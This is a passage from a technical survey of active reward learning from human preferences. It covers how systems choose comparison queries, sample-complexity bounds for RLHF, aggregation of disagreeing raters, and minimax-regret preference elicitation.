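The robot adds the regret in both directions, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of $w^P$ and $w^Q$ under its belief, and shows the pair of paths with the highest score. This *maximum regret* score differs from minimax regret, which is a rule for choosing a decision.

Ellis and colleagues restate the score with a difference in value instead of a ratio. In the running example, confusing $r_2$ with $r_4$ would lead the system to adopt B instead of C or the reverse. Either mistake loses 10, for a total of 20. But confusing $r_2$ with $r_3$ also has a total of 20, since adopting A instead of B loses 9 and the reverse loses 11. Because the totals are tied, the system may compare A with B and get an EPU of 8.25 when it could have had 10. The score depends on only two candidates at a time and doesn't measure how the answer would affect the choice under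 the others.

The score also ignores policies that are a good compromise but not the best for any single candidate, such as the safe policy in the earlier example with three gambles that usually lose 300. In that example, the score selects the query "second or third gamble?", which has an EVOI of 0, although the query "third gamble or safe?" has an EVOI of 1.

Wilde and colleagues present their method as a heuristic, without a guarantee. They tested it against information gain on simulated users, with ten questions per user and 200 repetitions:

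- In a driving task with four features, the two methods led to equally good behaviour, although information gain recovered the weights more accurately.
- In a version with more features, information gain still had a median error of about 5% in the cost of the path after ten questions. Maximum regret was close to zero after eight.
- In the last task, a mobile robot had to learn how its user felt about driving through 18 areas of a map. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions. With information gain, the mean error was still about 15% after eight. Both methods recovered the weights equally badly.

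The questions were also easier to answer. In the simpler driving task, the simulated users answered correctly 94% of the time with maximum regret and 84% with information gain, because two paths usually differ a lot when mistaking one for the other would lead to a much worse result. But the method needs an efficient way to find the best path for any set of weights, which many robots don't have.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, use queries to learn the difference in value between policies. In their example, a robot has time to collect only a few food items for a person. Every policy that might be best collects the cherry, and none collects the pear, so the person's opinion of either is irrelevant. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

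They first considered maximising information about which policy is best. They rejected this because the system would have to track a distribution over all policies, and because it matters little which of two nearly equal policies is better. In the running example, the system would compare A with the old clip, which gives 1 bit about which policy is best, rather than B with C, which gives only half a bit but has the higher EPU.

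Their method, IDRL, instead works in two steps. The system draws reward functions from its belief and finds the best policy for each, which gives it a list of plausible policies. It then picks the two whose difference in value is most uncertain,

$$\pi_1,\pi_2\in\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(V^{\pi}-V^{\pi'}\big),$$

and asks the question that gives the most information about this difference:

$$q^*\in\arg\max_q I\big(V^{\pi_1}-V^{\pi_2};\,\text{answer to }q\big).$$

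Lindner and colleagues use a Gaussian model, in which entropy depends only on the variance. In the running example, the difference between B and C has a variance of 100, and the other two differences each have a variance of 50. The system therefore focuses on B and C and asks the best question. If it used the plain entropy of the four possible differences, which ignores their size, it would focus on A and B or on A and C instead.

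IDRL does better than maximum regret in the example of the three gambles. It focuses on the second and third gambles, but if questions about the safe policy are also allowed, it selects "third gamble or safe?" because that question reduces the variance most. There is still no bound on how much worse its questions can be than the best ones. Lindner and colleagues argue only that once no uncertainty about the differences remains, the system can identify an optimal policy if its list contains one.

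Their experiments all used simulated answers, and showed large gains in some tasks and almost none in others. In the same driving simulation that Wilde and colleagues used, IDRL found better policies with fewer comparisons, but its advantage over information gain was small. That advantage was much larger in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with a simulated expert rating single clips. The table gives the average loss after 20 questions, compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

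| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, list of policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain did no better here than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. IDRL first selected clips near the start, then clips further along as the robot learned to travel further. But it took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods. Computing the list of policies only once cut this to 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but it also removed most of IDRL's advantage.

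Lindner and colleagues also trained neural networks on 1,400 comparisons in each of eight standard simulated control tasks. IDRL learned good policies faster on average, but in a few tasks, including the running robot HalfCheetah, it did worse than choosing questions at random. It also had more clips to choose from than the other methods, because it could generate them from its list of plausible policies. Removing this advantage usually made its results worse, so part of the benefit comes from having better clips rather than choosing better among them.

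Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide what the reward function is for. The designer supplies a function $f(r,r')$ that measures how well $r'$ would serve in place of $r$. The score of a question is how well two candidates drawn from the updated belief would agree on average:

$$\sum_j P(j;\psi)\sum_{i,i'}\psi(r_i\mid j)\,\psi(r_{i'}\mid j)\,f(r_i,r_{i'}).$$

They rewrite this so that the system needs to sample only from its current belief, and not again for each possible answer. For instance, $f$ can measure whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons or rank a set of trajectories similarly.

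An obvious choice for decisions, the value under $r$ of the best policy for $r'$, doesn't identify the best comparison in the running example. All three comparisons in the first table score 8, because this score treats the system as if it drew one reward candidate at random and adopted the best policy for it. If she prefers B to C, such a system would adopt A half the time and get 8 on average, although always adopting B would give it 10.

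Ellis and colleagues show that their score includes information gain as a special case if $f$ may also depend on the answers received so far. $f$ could then also be the value under $r$ of the best policy for the updated mean reward, which would make the score equal to the EPU. But computing it would again require solving a planning problem for every possible answer, so the score would no longer save computation.

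Golovin and Krause's guarantee for greedy choice would apply to this score if the expected agreement were adaptive submodular and never decreased. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that common scores in reward learning are not adaptive submodular and don't prove that theirs are.

### When the reward must work elsewhere

The best question for one decision can be useless for another. Suppose the system in the running example later has to choose between A and a new policy that is always worth 5. Comparing A with the old clip would give it all the information it needs to choose, with an EVOI of 2, while comparing B with C would have an EVOI of 0. Both comparisons give one bit in either setting. If a designer doesn't know what choices the system will face, maximising information about the whole reward function is therefore a reasonable hedge. Lindner and colleagues likewise note that their own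 method may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises.

Experiments by Ellis and colleagues suggest that the designer can do better if she knows something about the new setting. In each test, the system asked about one setting, and the researchers measured agreement on trajectories from another. The first test used artificial trajectories with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting. In the second, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient, and the researchers applied the learned reward to a different model of robot arm. Choosing queries by Ellis and colleagues' scores worked better than choosing them by information gain in both tests.

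How well a robot behaves in one situation can also predict its behaviour in new ones better than the accuracy of its learned reward does. In the driving task, Wilde and colleagues found that the severity of a robot's mistakes in new situations had a correlation of 0.92 with the severity of its mistakes in the original situation, but only 0.28 with the error in its reward weights. In the task with the 18 areas, neither measure predicted how well the robot would behave in new situations, because learning which areas to avoid on one route gave too little information about another.

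A robot can also vary the setting while it is learning. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to weigh travel time against the kind of ground it crosses. The robot draws several sets of reward weights from its belief, finds the best policy for each and runs it. Then it calculates the information gain for every pair of runs. It repeats this in imagined environments, such as one with gravel where there is now grass, and shows the user the most informative pair from any of them.

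Tung and colleagues tested this method, CRED, on ten simulated users in a grid world and on street maps. It learned an accurate reward within 15 questions, whereas comparisons of random runs took about 25 when they succeeded. In new grid worlds, policies based on CRED's learned reward fell short of the best by 0.7% on average, compared with 4.4% for random runs. This gain required both parts of CRED. The shortfall was 4.5% when it compared the best policies for different weights without changing the environment, and 4.8% when it changed the environment but generated runs in a simpler way. On the street maps, policies learned from random runs were only 0.33% short of the best, which left little room to improve. CRED aims to learn the reward function, has no guarantee, and must train a policy for every set of weights it considers.

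### Neural reward models

Most of these methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Modern systems usually learn it with a neural network, and maintaining a belief over all of the network's parameters takes too much computation. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep the belief over only 200 directions in which the parameters can vary. They update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The system can then sample many reward models from this belief to calculate the information gain of each pair of clips.

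They tested the method with 60 simulated comparisons in each of 12 tasks, including robot locomotion, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Overall, it predicted new answers at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty, and it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. Besides information gain, they tried choosing pairs by disagreement and by the entropy of the predicted answer. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five ways of representing uncertainty. This fits the mixed results Christiano and colleagues had with disagreement nine years earlier.

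The policies improved less than the reward models. All the active querying methods produced policies of similar quality, equal to or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Perhaps every reward model was already good enough for these tasks, so further accuracy would have no practical benefit. When the answers came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted them well, because the people had different preferences and each method had to treat them as one person. Zhou and Biyik's method targets the reward function. They offer no guarantee for the policy and leave the connection between reward learning and policy learning to future work.

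Ellis and colleagues tested their scores on language using comments from two Reddit forums. The queries were about which comments on a veterinary forum were better written, and the learned reward also had to work for a philosophy forum. Each comment was described by measures such as sentiment, readability and relevance to the original post. Both scores they tested did better than information gain. But the answers came from 50 randomly generated sets of weights, not from readers, and the reward was a weighted sum of about a dozen measures, far simpler than the reward models companies use to train language models. Ellis and colleagues leave reward models with many parameters to future work, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their approach will work for models that large.

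## How many comparisons a near-optimal policy needs

Most methods for choosing trajectory comparisons come without a guarantee about the resulting policy. Statistical theory shows that if a person's answers follow a known rule, enough comparisons of suitable trajectories will lead to a policy that is almost as good as the best. But the number of comparisons needed can be very large, especially when the person's answers are easy to predict.

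### The cost of near-certain answers

In the choice between Safe and Risky with $\gamma=1$, she picks the middling outcome over the bad one 95.26% of the time if the middling outcome's value $m$ is 3, and 99.91% of the time if it is 7. The system can collect many independent answers and adopt whichever of these two values makes the answers more probable.

The *Bhattacharyya coefficient* gives a limit on how often this goes wrong. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of an answer under the two values of $m$, the coefficient is

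$$B=\sqrt{pp'}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-p')}.$$

$B$ is 1 if an answer gives no information about which value is correct and 0 if one answer is enough to identify it. If both values are equally likely at the start, the probability of choosing the wrong one after $n$ answers is at most $\tfrac12B^n$.

For middling against bad, $B\approx 0.982$, and 128 comparisons are enough to bring the limit down to 5%. For "Safe or Risky?", her probability of answering "Safe" is 88% or 12%, so $B\approx 0.648$ and 6 comparisons are enough. These counts, calculated for this report, are more than necessary. An exact calculation gives 66 and 3, about the same ratio.

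Trajectory comparisons cost so much more because she almost always gives the same answer. With 66 comparisons, the best rule is to adopt Risky if she ever picks the bad outcome, and Safe otherwise. If $m=3$, she picks it about three times on average, and the other 63 answers tell the system very little. The problem gets much worse as she becomes more precise:

| Precision $\gamma$ | Comparisons of middling with bad | "Safe or Risky?" |
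|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86 | 52 |
| 1 | 128 | 6 |
| 3 | about 37,500 | 1 |

At $\gamma=3$, she picks the bad outcome only about once in 8,000 answers even if $m=3$, so the system typically needs many answers to observe a mistake.

### From answers to a near-optimal policy

The same coefficient leads to a general guarantee. A policy is *$\varepsilon$-optimal* if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's. A *link function* $\sigma$ turns a difference in total reward into the probability that she prefers the first trajectory, as the logistic model does.

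The slope of the link matters because the system infers the difference in reward from her answers. Where the curve is steep, a small change in the difference noticeably changes how often she prefers each trajectory. With $\gamma=1$, the logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 at a difference of 0, but only 0.045 at 3 and 0.0009 at 7. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest slope over all the differences that can occur.

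Suppose the system has $N$ reward candidates, one of them true, and $n$ answers about randomly drawn pairs of trajectories. It chooses the candidate $\hat r$ that makes the answers most probable, which is the method of *maximum likelihood*. For any candidate, let $B$ now be the average, over the pairs it might show, of the coefficient between that candidate's answer probabilities and the true ones. The probability that the candidate explains the answers at least as well as the truth is at most $B^n\le e^{-n(1-B)}$. Adding this up over all candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\rho$, the chosen one satisfies

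$$1-B\le \frac{\ln(N/\rho)}{n}.$$

So $\hat r$ predicts her answers well. The squared error in a predicted probability is at most $2(1-B)$ on average, and an error of $x$ in the difference in reward changes the probability by at least $\kappa x$. If $D_r$ is the difference in total reward between two trajectories under $r$, and $r^*$ is the true reward function, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(D_{\hat r}-D_{r^*})^2\big]\le\frac{2\ln(N/\rho)}{\kappa^2 n}.$$

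The system then adopts the policy $\hat\pi$ that is best for $\hat r$. Because $\hat r$ rates $\hat\pi$ at least as highly as the truly best policy $\pi^*$, the system loses no more than the average error in $D$ between a run of $\pi^*$ and a run of $\hat\pi$. These runs may not resemble the ones she compared. *Coverage* measures how serious this is. Let $C$ be a number such that no pair of runs is more than $C$ times as likely to come from the two policies as to appear in the data. The average squared error for the policies is then at most $C$ times the error on the data, so $\hat\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-optimal with probability at least $1-\rho$ if

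$$n\ge\frac{2C\ln(N/\rho)}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the data contain no motorway driving but a policy uses the motorway, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. The system doesn't know in advance which policy it will adopt, so the data must cover every policy that could be best for some candidate.

The guarantee is very loose in the Safe and Risky example. If every question compares a run of Safe with a run of Risky, $C$ is 1. With two candidates, $\rho=0.05$ and the slope taken at a difference of 7, the formula gives about 2.2 million comparisons to avoid a loss of 2 points. But 128 are enough, because comparing a good run with a middling one is just as informative as comparing a middling run with a bad one. The formula is so loose because it uses the slope at the flattest part of the curve for every comparison, and then squares it.

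### Collecting comparisons while learning

A robot that starts without data can improve its coverage by exploring. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to do this with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which is designed to observe rewards directly. An interface sits between the algorithm and the person. When the algorithm needs a trajectory's reward and the remaining candidate reward functions all give roughly the same value, the interface returns that value without asking the person. Otherwise, the person compares the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory many times. The interface then converts the share of comparisons the trajectory wins into a reward and discards the candidates that don't fit it.

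Any algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards can use this interface, and it needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with real rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the set of possible reward functions is, not on how long the algorithm runs. Wang and colleagues also give a more specialised method that needs fewer comparisons. It keeps every reward function that fits the answers nearly as well as the maximum-likelihood one, and repeatedly tries the policy that scores highest under any of them. If that policy performs worse than predicted, the answers rule out the reward function that gave it the high score.

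The bounds for both methods still contain a factor of $1/\kappa^2$. For a logistic link with $\gamma=1$ and a task of ten steps, each worth between 0 and 1, this factor is nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than standard reinforcement learning. Their bounds support this for the amount of practice, but not for the number of human answers. They conjecture that the smallest slope could be replaced by the slope at the differences that matter.

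Long trajectories are also hard to learn from because one answer covers many decisions. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a problem in which each label rates a whole trajectory. If two candidates differ on the best action at only one of $L$ steps, the information each label provides for telling them apart shrinks in proportion to $1/L^2$. A trajectory ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many labels to tell the candidates apart.

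All of this requires the link to be known. Wang and colleagues give an example with three end states. A person prefers the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% and the first to the third 90.3%. A logistic link fits these answers if the states are worth 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another link, which flattens once the difference exceeds 0.3, fits them equally well with values of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Suppose the system can take the second state for certain, or gamble on the first with probability 0.61 and the third with probability 0.39. The gamble averages −0.024 under the first explanation and 0.005 under the second, so the best action depends on the link. (The paper prints the two probabilities the wrong way round, and with those numbers the gamble is worse either way.)

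### When no reward function explains the answers

People's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a person prefers policy 1 to policy 2, policy 2 to policy 3, and policy 3 to policy 1, each with probability 2/3. No reward function predicts this, so there is no best policy in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues instead look for the *von Neumann winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, it picks one of the three policies at random with equal probability, and wins half its comparisons against each of them.

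A von Neumann winner always exists if the system may randomise in this way. It is the solution to a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose run she prefers wins. The system can find it by playing against itself. If her preference depends only on how a run ends, two learning algorithms can each control a copy of the task, and her answer gives one of them a point. Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithms' average play approaches a von Neumann winner. For preferences that depend on the whole trajectory, the researchers use a more general method, which again keeps every model that fits the data well.

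If a reward function does exist and nothing in the environment is random, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy. With random outcomes it may not be. Suppose $m$ is 3 and Risky gives the good outcome 40% of the time. Risky has an expected reward of 4 and Safe has 3, but a person who compares single runs without error prefers the run of Safe 60% of the time. Safe is therefore the von Neumann winner, because the game's payoff depends only on how often a policy wins, whatever the margin.

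### Bounds for language models

When developers train a language model on comparisons, they usually penalise it for moving too far from a *reference model*, typically the version it started from. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this penalty to simplify the coverage requirement. If the penalty has weight $1/\eta$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives any reply at most $e^{\eta}$ times as often as the reference model. Comparisons that cover the reference model's replies therefore also cover, to some degree, every policy that could turn out to be best. With logistic answers, it is enough to have

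$$n\ge\frac{6\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C\ln(N/\rho)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $C$ measures how well they cover the reference model. The system can simply train on the fitted reward, without correcting for its uncertainty.

This bound grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times the data rather than a hundred times. This is because the penalty makes the objective curve smoothly around its best point, where a small error in the reward causes little loss. But $\varepsilon$ measures the loss in reward and penalty combined. The constant $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ also rises from about 120 at $\eta=1$ to 1.8 million at $\eta=5$, so the guarantee is strongest for models that training hardly changes.

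*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) studies the case where the prompts in the data don't vary in every way that affects the reward. The data then can't determine the reward exactly, no matter how many answers there are for those prompts. The trained policy can still be good if the missing variation matters little. Under the paper's coverage assumption, its error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, but the bound's constant factor grows if the data are much less informative about some features than about others.

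A developer can also choose which replies people compare. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves upper and lower limits on the policy's loss that both depend on the same quantity,

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}(\theta^*)\big),$$

where $\theta^*$ contains the unknown parameters of the best policy. Roughly, $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the comparisons reveal about each direction in which the parameters can vary, and $I$ measures how much an error in that direction costs. Suppose there are two directions, errors in the first cost nine times as much, and every comparison informs only one of them. If a share $w$ goes to the first, the quantity is $9/w+1/(1-w)$. An even split gives 20, but spending three quarters of the comparisons on the first gives 16, the lowest possible value.

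This design has a guarantee for the policy, but the ideal choice depends on $\theta^*$, which nobody knows before collecting the answers. The paper uses the reference model's parameters instead and bounds the resulting loss in terms of their distance from $\theta^*$. This substitution is reasonable when training changes the model only slightly.

### When the answers come from many people

The bounds based on a reward function assume that one person gave all the answers. In practice, a company pools comparisons from many people who disagree, and may have only one answer from each. A natural goal is the policy with the highest average utility, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that single pairwise comparisons can't always identify it, even with unlimited data and a known logistic link.

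Their proof uses a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones. With $\gamma=10$, suppose 4.8% of people value option X at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value X at 0 and each of the other options at 0.01. X has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other option. But the two groups balance so that every option wins half its comparisons with every other. The data look the same whichever option is X, so a system can only guess. With many options, no method can guarantee to get closer to the best average utility than a factor of

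$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

when utilities lie between 0 and 1. The factor is only 1.08 at $\gamma=1$ but 5 at $\gamma=10$. The curve of the link is again to blame, since a person who cares a hundred times as much can't win a comparison a hundred times as often.

Standard reward learning can do worse than this limit. It fits a single reward function to everyone, and that function ranks the options by the share of comparisons they win. Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case factor is at least about $\gamma$, and that it can grow exponentially in $\gamma$ when the policy must stay close to a reference model. Training towards the von Neumann winner among the permitted policies achieves the best possible factor with or without this constraint. This is a strong argument for it, although we can infer little from a worst case about the loss in typical data.

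Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain why people with strong preferences lose influence. When differences between replies are normally distributed, standard fitting weights each person by the average variance of their answers, so someone whose answers are nearly certain gets almost no weight. In one of their examples, 70% of people gain 1 point from an option and 30% lose 3. The option's average value is −0.2, but it wins 52.6% of comparisons with an alternative worth 0 to everyone, so standard fitting ranks it higher.

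They propose fitting a reward that agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible, ignoring the size of each majority. If people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility, so this method recovers the right order. When utility is a weighted sum of known features, the method's error after $n$ answers shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. In simulations with models of real users, and without assuming symmetry, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But it would still choose the worse option in their example with the 70% and the 30%, which isn't symmetric, because the majority there prefers that option.

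### Whether a third option helps

Suppose half of a model's users prefer formal replies and half prefer casual ones, equally strongly. If they compare formal, neutral and casual replies in pairs, each reply wins half of its comparisons, just as it would if nobody cared about tone. Having each user choose a favourite from all three can distinguish these cases. Each reply would get a third of the choices if nobody cared about tone, but the neutral reply gets only 12% if users are split and a step in tone is worth $2/\gamma$ to each of them.

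*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies an earlier theorem from economics to show that this works in general. With one choice among three or more options from each of infinitely many users, the data determine the whole distribution of preferences, and therefore the average utility. The theorem requires logistic noise, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, options that vary enough in those features, and no connection between who the users are and which options they see. It also excludes distributions with too many extreme preferences. Pairwise comparisons would be enough if each user answered many varied questions, but the number of questions per user has to grow with the number of features.

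They tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who answered one question each. When users chose between two options, a method that sorts users into types and trains a model for each predicted the preferences of the opposite types with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. When users chose among three, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both opposite types but fell slightly for the third type, from 65.1% to 63.4%. The gain on the opposite types is modest, since models trained with knowledge of each user's type reached 76% and 77% on them.

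Adding a third option to each question can reveal X in the example by Gölz and colleagues. When people choose among X and two other options, X gets 34.4% of the choices and the others get 32.8% each, so a system would need thousands of answers to detect the difference. It must also use the three-way choices directly, without splitting them into pairs. Gölz and colleagues show that their limit still applies to methods that split larger questions into pairs and never favour an option that loses to every other. Standard reward learning and the von Neumann winner both meet the second condition. If X loses each of its pairwise comparisons by a tiny margin, these methods reject it, although it has by far the highest average utility.

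*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward, and recommends collecting information about the people who answer. But even with complete data, averaging requires an assumption about how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The logistic model infers that strength from how consistently each person answers, using the same $\gamma$ for everyone. It therefore can't distinguish a careful rater with mild preferences from a careless rater with strong ones, and the "average utility" gives extra weight to careful raters.

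A different kind of third option lets people decline to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that forced choices between two replies can't distinguish lasting disagreement from hidden answers of "neither", so an even split may mean that people are divided or that most of them have no preference. Recording abstentions removes part of this ambiguity, but it makes the reward harder to fit if people abstain because their own goals conflict. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, the fitting problem isn't convex for any model of such answers that behaves sensibly in extreme cases. Fitting may then end at a reward other than the maximum-likelihood one, and their error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as the data grow.

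## Queries that limit the worst-case loss without a prior

A system with a new user may have no basis for a prior over her reward function. It can instead track the set of reward functions that fit her answers so far, without assigning them probabilities. It then chooses the policy with *minimax regret*, the one whose largest possible loss over that set is smallest.

### Regret without probabilities

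Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of reward functions that are still possible. The *pairwise maximum regret* of adopting policy $\pi$ when $\pi'$ was available is the most that this choice could cost her:

$$\mathrm{PMR}(\pi,\pi')=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V_r^{\pi'}-V_r^{\pi}\big].$$

The *maximum regret* of $\pi$ is its worst case against any alternative, and minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

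$$\mathrm{MR}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{PMR}(\pi,\pi'),\qquad \mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal R)=\min_{\pi}\mathrm{MR}(\pi).$$

This amounts to a game in which the system picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward function and the alternative that make the choice look worst. In the running example, the regrets are:

| Policy | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | Maximum | Maximum after "B" | Maximum after "C" |
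|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

If the system asks nothing, it adopts A, whose pairwise maximum regret is 9, both against B under $r_2$ and against C under $r_4$. B can fall 11 short of A and 10 short of C. If the system asks "B or C?" and she answers without error, it adopts the policy she names, and its worst-case loss falls from 9 to 1 with either answer.

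The question "Is A worth more than 5?" gives no such guarantee. If she says no, $r_2$ and $r_4$ remain. A loses 9 under both, while B and C each lose 10 under one of them, so the system keeps A and the limit on the loss stays at 9. This choice is very cautious, and a Bayesian system would switch to B or C after the same answer. If the system is allowed to randomise, it can toss a coin between B and C, which limits the expected loss to 5.

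Much of the earlier work on robust planning used *maximin*, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value and can be even more cautious than minimax regret. Suppose policy A is worth 1 under both of two reward functions, and policy B is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Maximin picks A. Minimax regret picks B, because B falls short of the better policy by at most 1, whereas A can fall short by 9.

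Minimax regret never rises as noiseless answers come in, because each answer leaves the adversary fewer reward functions to choose from. The system can stop querying once the regret falls below a level the designer accepts.

### Rewards known only within limits

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies this criterion to MDPs whose rewards are known only through linear constraints, such as that a reward lies between 2 and 5. A noiseless comparison of two policies also gives a linear constraint, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards.

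There are infinitely many possible reward functions, so the system can't check them all. It starts with a short list of bad cases, each made up of a reward function and its best policy. A linear programme finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against this list. A second programme then finds the worst case for that policy among all possible reward functions. If the policy has more regret in this case than in any on the list, the system adds the case and repeats both steps. Otherwise, it has found the minimax-regret policy.

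The second programme is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action, so solving it exactly is practical only for small MDPs. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting these variables take fractional values. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, but any error makes the approximate figure too low, so a system that uses it to decide when to stop querying no longer has a guarantee on its worst-case loss.

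Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) gives a way to keep an upper limit on regret when there are too many policies to list. The adversary needs only policies that are best for some possible reward function, but even these are usually too numerous. The algorithm builds a partial list and calculates $\varepsilon$, the most value that the missing policies could add under any reward function. Adding $\varepsilon$ to the regret computed from the partial list gives an upper limit on the true regret. In tests on small random MDPs, $\varepsilon$ fell to well under 1% of its starting value after 500 policies. As answers arrive, the algorithm replaces policies that can no longer be best with new ones.

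The regret calculation can also be used to choose queries. The 2009 paper uses bound queries about single rewards, each with its threshold halfway between the reward's current limits. Its *current-solution strategy* considers the policy that the system would adopt now and the adversary's alternative. It scores each reward by multiplying the gap between its limits by the expected number of times that a policy collects it, then asks about the reward with the highest score. A reward with a gap of 10 that the policies collect 0.1 times on average scores 1, while one with a gap of 2 that they collect five times scores 10. A reward that neither policy collects scores zero, and knowing it more precisely is unlikely to reduce the regret.

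Regan and Boutilier tested this strategy on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, using error-free simulated answers. Regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the system needed the rest to prove it. At the end, the total width of the reward intervals was still 67.8% of its original size. A rule that always halved the widest interval reduced the total to 15.6%, but it lowered regret more slowly because it asked about rewards that hardly affected the decision.

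In a second test, the system had to divide computing resources between two servers whose demand changed over time. To answer a question, a server had to run a computationally demanding simulation. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which asked about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. When based on maximin, the same strategy asked about 68% of the pairs.

These questions assume that people can separate an immediate reward from what it leads to. Someone may rate a doorway highly only because the room behind it is pleasant, and the system would then count the room's value twice. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this problem and note that comparing policies or trajectories would avoid it. But they consider policy comparisons demanding, and suggest summarising trajectories by how often the relevant events occur.

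### Comparing a sure outcome with a gamble

A person with no scale in mind will find it hard to say whether a reward exceeds 0.6. A *standard-gamble query* supplies the scale by asking her to choose between a sure outcome and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability $l$ and the worst one otherwise. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, choosing the sure outcome gives the cardinal information that it is worth more than $l$.

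"Safe or Risky?" is a standard gamble with $l=0.5$, and a noiseless answer to it lowers minimax regret from 2 to zero.

*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) shows how to choose the outcome and the probability $l$. Raising $l$ makes "yes" more informative and "no" less so. The regret that remains after each answer is a piecewise linear function of $l$, so the system can find exactly where the two functions cross. The $l$ at that point gives the largest guaranteed reduction in regret.

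This rule often fails, because every available question may have an answer that doesn't reduce the regret. The threshold question about A has such an answer. In simulated auctions with three goods, the rule stalled after at most five questions in every run, with an average minimax regret of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Averaging the reductions from the two answers doesn't fix the problem, because the system may then pick an $l$ at the edge of the known interval, where the informative answer is impossible, and ask the same question forever. Wang and Boutilier therefore weight each reduction by the probability of the answer, assuming that all utilities within the limits are equally likely. They prove that as long as some regret remains, the question with the highest expected reduction has at least one answer that lowers the regret. In the auctions, this rule brought the average regret below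 0.1 within 20 questions, and the actual loss was below 0.1 after five.

The rule reintroduces a prior, but only to choose questions. A wrong prior may lead the system to ask more questions, but it doesn't affect the guarantee on the decision. Wang and Boutilier drew users' utilities for flights from a sharply peaked distribution. With a rough approximation of that distribution as its prior, the system found the best decision within four questions in every run. It also lowered regret quickly with a uniform prior, even though that prior was wrong.

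### Offering several options

Viappiani and Boutilier proved a version of their equivalence between recommendations and queries that needs no prior. They define the *setwise maximum regret* of a set $S$ as the most she could lose by having to take her favourite from it:

$$\mathrm{SMR}(S)=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[\max_{\pi}V_r^{\pi}-\max_{\pi\in S}V_r^{\pi}\Big].$$

When the same set is used as a query, its *worst-case regret* $\mathrm{WR}(S)$ is the highest minimax regret that could remain after she answers. WR never exceeds SMR, because the system can always carry out the option she picks.

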